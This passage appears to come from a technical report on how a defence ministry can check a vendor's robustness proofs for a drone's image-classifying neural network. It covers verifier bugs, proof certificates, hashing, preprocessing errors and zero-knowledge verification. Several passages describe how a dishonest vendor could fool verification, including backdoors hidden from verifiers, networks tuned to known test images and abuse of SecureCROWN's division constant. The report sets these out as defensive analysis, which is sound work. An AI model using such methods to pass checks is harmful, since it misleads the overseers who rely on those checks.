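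The certificate covers only Kind 2's internal version of the system, which the program produces by translating the user's file. To look for translation errors, Mebsout and Tinelli translated the same file with JKind, a model checker written by a different team in a different programming language. They then used Kind 2 to prove that the two versions behave alike. This makes an undetected error less likely but still possible, since both translators could make the same mistake. A ministry could look for errors in how ONNX files are read by comparing the results of two independently written programs.

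NASA also commissioned a parallel study from Kestrel Technology and Honeywell. In it, Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt assessed soundness problems in three categories of formal methods tools, simulated the qualification of two tool sets, and examined the risks of chaining tools together. Neural network verifiers often chain a converter, a bound-propagation library and a commercial solver.

### Neural networks in civil aviation

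EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied neural network verifiers with Collins Aerospace. In April 2023, it published the results of their joint project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). The test case was a network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The team used formal methods and statistics to assess the quality of the data and whether the network was stable, robust and behaving as intended.

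EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet key certification objectives in its machine learning guidance. This supports the ministry's request for robustness proofs, but the report recommends no specific tools, so it does not endorse any vendor's verifier. EASA's summary lists scalability and applicability as the main challenges and does not discuss false "holds" verdicts or proof certificates. The project ended before SoundnessBench revealed the bugs in leading verifiers, although Zombori and colleagues had already made MIPVerify return a false verdict in 2021.

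EASA intended ForMuLA's results to inform MLEAP, a research project it launched in May 2022. MLEAP studied robustness, the quality of training data, and the performance of networks on new data. EASA plans to use the project's final report when it writes rules for AI. The agency has also released a third issue of its guidance for comment, extending it to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

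Engineers at Collins Aerospace have continued to test verifiers on industrial networks. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* addresses which inputs to verify. The conditions in which an aircraft system is meant to work rarely form a box. For example, low temperatures may occur only at high altitude, but a box would also include low temperatures near the ground. Liu proposes approximating these conditions with a convex hull, which current verifiers can handle directly. The ministry would then have to check that the hull includes all the conditions that matter, because a proof would not cover inputs outside it.

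A joint committee of two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has also been working on a standard for machine learning in aircraft since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

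The target has since slipped to the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and puts the committee's next meeting on 7 December. The supporting information, the use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027. A contract signed now can refer to a dated draft, but the vendor and the ministry should agree on what happens if the final text differs.

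American research on the subject is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates verification methods for machine learning in aircraft and reports that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence. It was published in June 2026, but the work it covers ended in September 2024, before the VNN-COMP results of 2025 and 2026.

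### Military guidance

Civil rules apply to a military drone only if the ministry or its airworthiness authority adopts them. DO-330 is fairly easy to adopt because its committee also meant it for use outside aviation. According to Pothon, an adopter must declare that DO-330 applies, define criteria for the effects of tool errors, and assign a qualification level to each criterion. The ministry could set a stricter level than TQL-5 for any verifier whose "holds" verdicts it cannot check.

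Defence departments have issued their own guidance on testing AI. In December 2024, the US defence department published Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in February 2025 it published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. The UK published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO calls for an alliance-wide approach to testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

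The ministry should not assume that any of these texts requires a robustness verifier to be sound, or that compliance with them shows that it is. It should ask the issuing office which clauses in the current edition apply to a vendor's verification software, and whether they require independent checking or proof certificates. If the answer is unclear, the contract itself has to state the requirement.

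With narrow exceptions, US law bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational testing of a major system that their company supplies. This protects the independence of trials with the finished drone, but a robustness proof usually comes from the vendor's development work, long before those trials.

The US defence department has a practice similar to tool qualification, called *accreditation*. Before officials rely on a simulation, they must formally decide that it is acceptable for a particular purpose. The ministry could similarly ask which decision will rest on a neural network verifier's verdict and what evidence supports using the verifier for that decision, even though the verifier is not a simulation of the drone.

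In 1991, the UK's interim Defence Standard 00-55 called for formal specification and mathematical proof for safety-critical software. The Ministry of Defence later moved to rules that set goals and let contractors choose the methods.

NASA and the US defence research agency DARPA have also funded research on proof certificates. The NASA contract behind the Kind 2 study funded Mebsout and Tinelli's work. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) lists HACMS, a DARPA programme on secure military vehicles, among the funders of research on solvers and model checkers that produce proofs. These projects developed and tested the technique on conventional software, which is different from requiring a certificate before accepting a neural network.

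## Accepting a vendor's certificate without trusting the vendor's verifier

A proof certificate shows that the network in one file has the property in another file, but the ministry is buying a drone. To get from the files to the drone, it needs an argument with five premises for each test image:

1. The checker is correct.
2. The property that it checked is the one in the contract.
3. The network in the proof is the one the vendor delivered.
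4. The drone's rounding errors stay within the margin that the proof leaves for them.
5. Preprocessing keeps the drone's real inputs inside the verified set.

If all five are true, no alteration covered by the contract changes the drone's answer for that image. None of the five concerns the vendor's verifier, and the ministry does not need to know which verifier the vendor used, because a bug in it can only leave the vendor without a valid proof.

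### The checker and the property

The first premise fails if a bug makes the checker accept a false proof. The best evidence against such a bug is a machine-checked proof that the checker is correct, like the one Desmartin and colleagues wrote in Imandra for certificates without lemmas. The ministry can also test the checker by damaging valid certificates. For the small network with two hidden neurons, it could delete one of the two cases, make a weight negative, or lower the constant from 0.6 to 0.4 so that the property is false. The checker has to reject all three.

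Such tests can expose a bug but cannot rule out others. A second checker from a different team makes an undetected bug less likely. *PICID* uses the Alethe format partly because several existing checkers can read it, including formally verified ones. The ministry should also reject any proof with holes (unproved steps), even if the checker finds no faulty step.

The ministry can supply the evidence for the second premise by writing the property files itself, using the contract and its own images. Its script may contain mistakes too, so the ministry should test that each original image lies inside its set and that images altered by slightly more than the radius lie outside. It should also count the proofs. Because PICID could not handle "or" in a property, its developers split each ten-class MNIST property into nine queries, one for each rival class. With nine queries per image, 500 images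 need 4,500 proofs, and an image is uncertified if any of its proofs is missing.

### The network in the proof and the network on the drone

The third premise can fail without any dishonesty. A vendor might retrain the network a week before delivery and send the old proofs. The ministry can detect this with a cryptographic *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash under the standard method SHA-256. The ministry can match the proof to the drone as follows:

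1. It computes the hash of the delivered ONNX file and of any separate files that hold the weights.
2. It runs the checker on exactly those files, instead of on a description of the network inside the certificate.
3. It compiles the network for the drone itself, and records the compiler's version and settings.
4. It reads the program back from the drone and confirms that the hash matches.
5. It runs the same images through the drone and through ONNX Runtime, and compares the scores.

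The last step needs to compare margins as well as classes. If the vendor writes the proof for the small network with the constant 0.6 but delivers the network with 0.4, the two versions choose different classes only for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, but their margins differ by 0.2 on every input.

A vendor may refuse the third step because it tunes the compiled program by hand. The ministry then depends on the comparison of scores, which would miss a program that gives wrong outputs only on rare inputs. Compiling also changes the weights, because many compilers merge a rescaling layer into the layer before it and must round the merged weights. Either the proof must use the rounded weights, or the allowance for rounding must cover the difference.

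A certificate can refer to the right network but describe it incorrectly. Marabou's queries include bounds for every hidden neuron, computed from the input bounds before the search starts. In an example by Desmartin and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and a hidden neuron receives 2x₁ + x₂, so its bounds are 0 and 3. If a bug set the upper bound to 2, a valid proof could leave out every input for which 2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2. The checker, or the program that prepares its input, therefore has to recompute these bounds.

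### From the camera to the verified set

For the fourth premise, the ministry needs a proven allowance for rounding errors like Murray's, and the checker must show that the margin exceeds it. The vendor can calculate the allowance and an independent expert can repeat the calculation, but both need details of the drone's arithmetic from the chip's manufacturer. A software update that switches the drone from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic would invalidate the result. Szász and colleagues note that an attacker can hide a backdoor from a verifier only with enough information about the environment where the network will run. Buying the drone's computer from a different supplier would make such an attack harder.

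Preprocessing is everything that happens to a picture between the camera and the network, such as cropping, resizing and rescaling the brightness values. A mistake here can make a valid proof worthless. For example, a common step subtracts the average brightness and divides by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a brightness change of 2/255 becomes 8/255 at the network's input. If the property file still gives the radius as 2/255, the proof covers brightness changes of only 0.5/255, which is half the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The original is then the only 8-bit image the proof covers.

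Resizing an image can enlarge an alteration. Changes of at most 2/255 stay within that limit if every new pixel is an average of old ones, but *bicubic* resizing, a common method that keeps edges sharp, also uses negative weights. Halfway between two pixels, one standard version gives the four nearest pixels in a row the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. An attacker who brightens the middle two by 2/255 and darkens the outer two by the same amount changes the result by 2.5/255. Resizing in both directions can raise this to about 3.1/255, which puts the resized image outside the verified set.

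The engineers who wrote the preprocessing code can give it to the ministry, which can then calculate the largest possible change at the network's input. The vendor can instead add the resizing to the network as a first layer and prove robustness for the camera's own pixels, but the verifier then has to handle many more inputs.

A more basic problem is that the drone will almost never receive a picture from the test set. Even a new photograph of the same tank from another angle lies outside all the verified sets. The drone could instead certify each picture as it arrives, since the certifier by Tobler and colleagues takes only about 8 milliseconds per output. If it certifies a picture at radius ε, every picture within that distance has the same class. That includes the original if the picture was altered by no more than ε, so the alteration cannot have changed the answer. Without such a certifier,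 the ministry has to treat the test images as a sample and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest.

### Four ways to check the claim

The ministry can replace or supplement the vendor's verdicts in four ways, all of which require access to the weights.

| Option | What else the ministry needs | Computing time | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the vendor's verifier | The software, its licences and its settings | The same as the vendor's | The whole verifier and any solver it calls |
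| Run several unrelated verifiers | Tools that support the network, and people who can configure them | The sum of all the runs | That the tools do not share an error |
| Check proof certificates | The proofs and a checker | From a few per cent to several times the time to find the proofs | The checker and its parsers |
| Run a verified certifier | A network with a suitable design and training | Minutes to hours per network, then milliseconds per image | The theorem prover, its assumptions and the parsers |

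The ministry still has to establish the last four premises whichever option it chooses. Proof certificates require the least trust, but verifiers can produce them only for fairly small ReLU networks. For larger networks, or ones with functions such as softmax, the ministry has to choose between a second verifier and repeated sampling. It can avoid this choice by writing limits on network size and layer types into the contract before the vendor starts training.

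### Whether agreement between verifiers counts as evidence

Agreement between two verifiers is strong evidence only if they fail on different images. Suppose each wrongly approves 1% of non-robust images. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1 in 10,000 of these images. But if half of each verifier's errors come from shared code and affect the same images, both approve about 0.5%, or 50 times as many, so adding the second verifier only halves the error rate.

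SoundnessBench can roughly test whether α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which share the auto_LiRPA library, make errors independently. The pooling bug in that library made both wrongly return "holds" on the same ten of the 206 planted counterexamples. If each had made ten errors at random, they would have shared about 0.5 errors on average.

The table groups entrants in the 2026 competition by what they have in common, based mostly on the descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected. Zonotopes and star sets are shapes that enclose the values a layer can produce.

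| What they share | Verifiers |
|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple |
| CROWN's methods, in separate code | Bright, Vibecheck |
| A Gurobi licence | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright, Vibecheck; optional for ACT and nnenum |
| Star sets | NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck |
| Zonotopes | CORA, PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Vibecheck |
| A university team | NNV and n2v; nnenum and Vibecheck |

PyRAT and CORA are better checks on α,β-CROWN than NeuralSAT is, since they rely on zonotopes and neither lists Gurobi, but they prove fewer properties. A ministry that accepted only the "holds" verdicts that CORA also reached would have had to discard more than half of α,β-CROWN's in the main track, though CORA did not enter every benchmark.

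Verifiers with separate code can still make the same mistake. Most of them assume that the network computes without rounding errors, so they may all approve a network that fails on the drone. Two teams may also misread an unclear standard in the same way. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain.

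Disagreement between the verifiers is more useful than agreement, because the ministry can settle it by running the counterexample. When both tools report "holds", the ministry has to estimate how much they have in common, and nobody can do that precisely.

### When the vendor will not reveal the weights

None of the four options works if the vendor keeps the weights secret. The weights may be hard to keep secret anyway, since every drone carries a copy and an enemy could capture a drone. The ministry can start by offering a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor still refuses, someone or something else has to examine the weights.

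A laboratory that both sides trust could run the checker, compile the network, and give the ministry the compiled program's hash to compare with the hash of the program on the drone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that such third parties are rarely practical, because audits are expensive and require scarce expertise and strong security, and often no candidate is acceptable to both sides. These objections are weaker here because running a proof checker takes less expertise than judging how someone trained a model, and governments already have laboratories that handle military secrets. A foreign vendor may still refuse to send its weights to such a laboratory.

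Secure hardware could take the laboratory's place. Some processors can run a program in a protected part of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. The vendor would send the weights in encrypted form, and the processor would run the checker and sign a statement naming the program, the network's hash and the result. The ministry would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of the signing key, because a vendor with a stolen key could sign any result. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow.

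The third possibility is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The vendor first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the committed network has the property. Much of the work in this area concerns proofs of inference, which show that a committed network gave a certain answer to one input. Zero-knowledge proofs of robustness also exist. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, present a system called PANDA that works as follows:

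1. The vendor runs CROWN's bound propagation in whole numbers, because such proofs cannot easily handle floating-point arithmetic.
2. It commits to the weights and to every intermediate result, including the lines that enclose each neuron.
3. It proves that each matrix calculation is correct and that each line really encloses its activation function.
4. It proves that the final bound satisfies the robustness claim.

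Checking the lines takes little work. For a ReLU, the upper line only has to be at or above the function at both ends of the neuron's range, because a ReLU never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. The tanh function curves both ways, so PANDA checks the line at the two ends and at the two points where tanh has the same slope as the line, which are the only places where the gap between the line and the curve can be smallest.

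The table gives average results per property for networks trained on MNIST, using one processor core.

| Activation function | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 16,000 | 23 s | 1 s | 3 MB |
| ReLU | about 1.9 million | 102 s | 5 s | 9 MB |
| ReLU | about 2.9 million | 226 s | 10 s | 17 MB |
| Tanh | about 2.9 million | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |

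For 500 images and the largest ReLU network, the vendor would need about 31 hours and the ministry about 80 minutes. CROWN alone takes less than half a second per image. FairProof, an earlier system, works through combinations of active and inactive neurons. It ran out of time or memory on all five properties when Zhong and colleagues tried it on the smallest network in the table.

PANDA's proofs show that the vendor followed the rules of its integer calculation, but Zhong and colleagues have not established that these rules produce sound bounds. PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales a number, even an upper bound, which a sound method would round up. On the MNIST networks, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% on average. PANDA confirmed every property in the tests, but CROWN had already proved all of them, so the tests could not have revealed a false approval. Azkaban, another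 system from 2026, uses intervals to keep the bounds provably sound. According to Zhong and colleagues, its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger than PANDA's.

PANDA's published code also would not protect a vendor's weights, because it leaves out the parts that hide them. Even a full version would reveal the number and size of the layers, unless the vendor added dummy layers. PANDA does not split hard cases into easier ones, so it can prove only what a single run of bound propagation proves. A single run proved 3 of 100 properties for one small network that detects text written by robots.

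*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a system that would instead let the vendor and the ministry compute the bound together, without the ministry seeing the network's weights or the vendor seeing the test images. It took between 0.1 and 200 seconds on fully connected networks with up to ten layers, and its verdicts always matched CROWN's. But it assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and a dishonest vendor could enter the weights of another network.

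Such a vendor could also exploit SecureCROWN's arithmetic, which adds 0.0001 to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a neuron is always active but its input never exceeds 0.0001, the slope of its upper line is at most half the correct value, so the bound is false. A vendor could create such neurons by shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's, as Tobler and colleagues did to defeat Leino's certifier. Song and colleagues analyse how the constant affects the bounds, but their protocol outputs "robust" whenever the computed bound is above zero.

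A zero-knowledge proof of robustness also does not show that the drone runs the committed network. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution for online services, where the provider proves for every answer that the committed network produced it. A drone could hardly do this in flight. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) reports that such proofs require a lot of computation and lose precision by using fixed-point numbers. The ministry could instead record the drone's pictures and answers, and later require proofs for a random selection.

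### An invented acceptance test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A contract requires that the network provably gives the correct answer on at least 90% of 1,000 test images under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The network is a small ReLU network, so the vendor can supply proof certificates.

The ministry draws the images at random from its own collection, but only after the vendor has delivered the network and the ministry has recorded its hash. Luck and colleagues describe an attack that shows why the order matters. A dishonest provider sees the test data first and trains a decision tree on it, adding a ring of near copies around each point, all labeled 0. One model trained this way passed a test that required 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of fresh data from the same source. A vendor who knew the images could similarly make a network that is robust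 in small boxes around them, so that every certificate is true, but useless everywhere else.

The test produces these results:

| Outcome | Images | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| The network misclassifies the unaltered image | 52 | No |
| The ministry's own attack finds a counterexample | 31 | No |
| The checker accepts proofs for all rival classes | 846 | Yes |
| The checker rejects a proof | 7 | No |
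| The vendor's verifier runs out of time | 41 | No |
| The checker runs out of time | 23 | No |

The ministry may state that, if the five premises hold, the delivered network gives the correct answer to every permitted alteration of 846 images. That is 84.6% of the images, so the network misses the target. The true share for these images could be as high as 91.7%, because 71 cases are still open. Since the images are a random sample, the ministry may also state with 95% confidence that the network is correct and robust on at least 82.5% of its whole collection. To claim 90% for the whole collection, the ministry would need about 916 accepted proofs, and at most 917 are possible.

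If the ministry counted the 64 timeouts as passes, the network would meet the target with 91.0%. Leaving them out of the total would have almost the same effect, since 846 out of 936 is 90.4%. But images that time out are less likely to be robust than the rest, because verifiers tend to finish quickly when the margin is large and to run out of time when it is close to zero or when the attack has missed a counterexample. All 64 could be non-robust. Counting timeouts as passes would also favor slow verifiers, since one that never finished would leave 917 timeouts and the network would pass with no proof of robustness for any image.

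Counting the 23 cases in which only the checker ran out of time would mean trusting the vendor's verifier, because the checker did not confirm its answer of "holds".

The vendor may repair the seven rejected proofs and spend more time on the timeouts, since a valid proof counts even if it arrives late. With 54 more accepted proofs, the network would pass. But if the vendor retrains the network, the hash changes and the old proofs no longer apply. The ministry must then also draw new images, because the vendor has seen the first 1,000. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data for the same reason.

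Suppose the ministry later finds a counterexample for one of the seven images whose proofs were rejected. The vendor's verifier was then wrong to report "holds" for that image, and if the ministry had relied on the verifier's verdicts, it would have to doubt all 876 of them. The 846 accepted proofs remain valid because none of them depends on the verifier.
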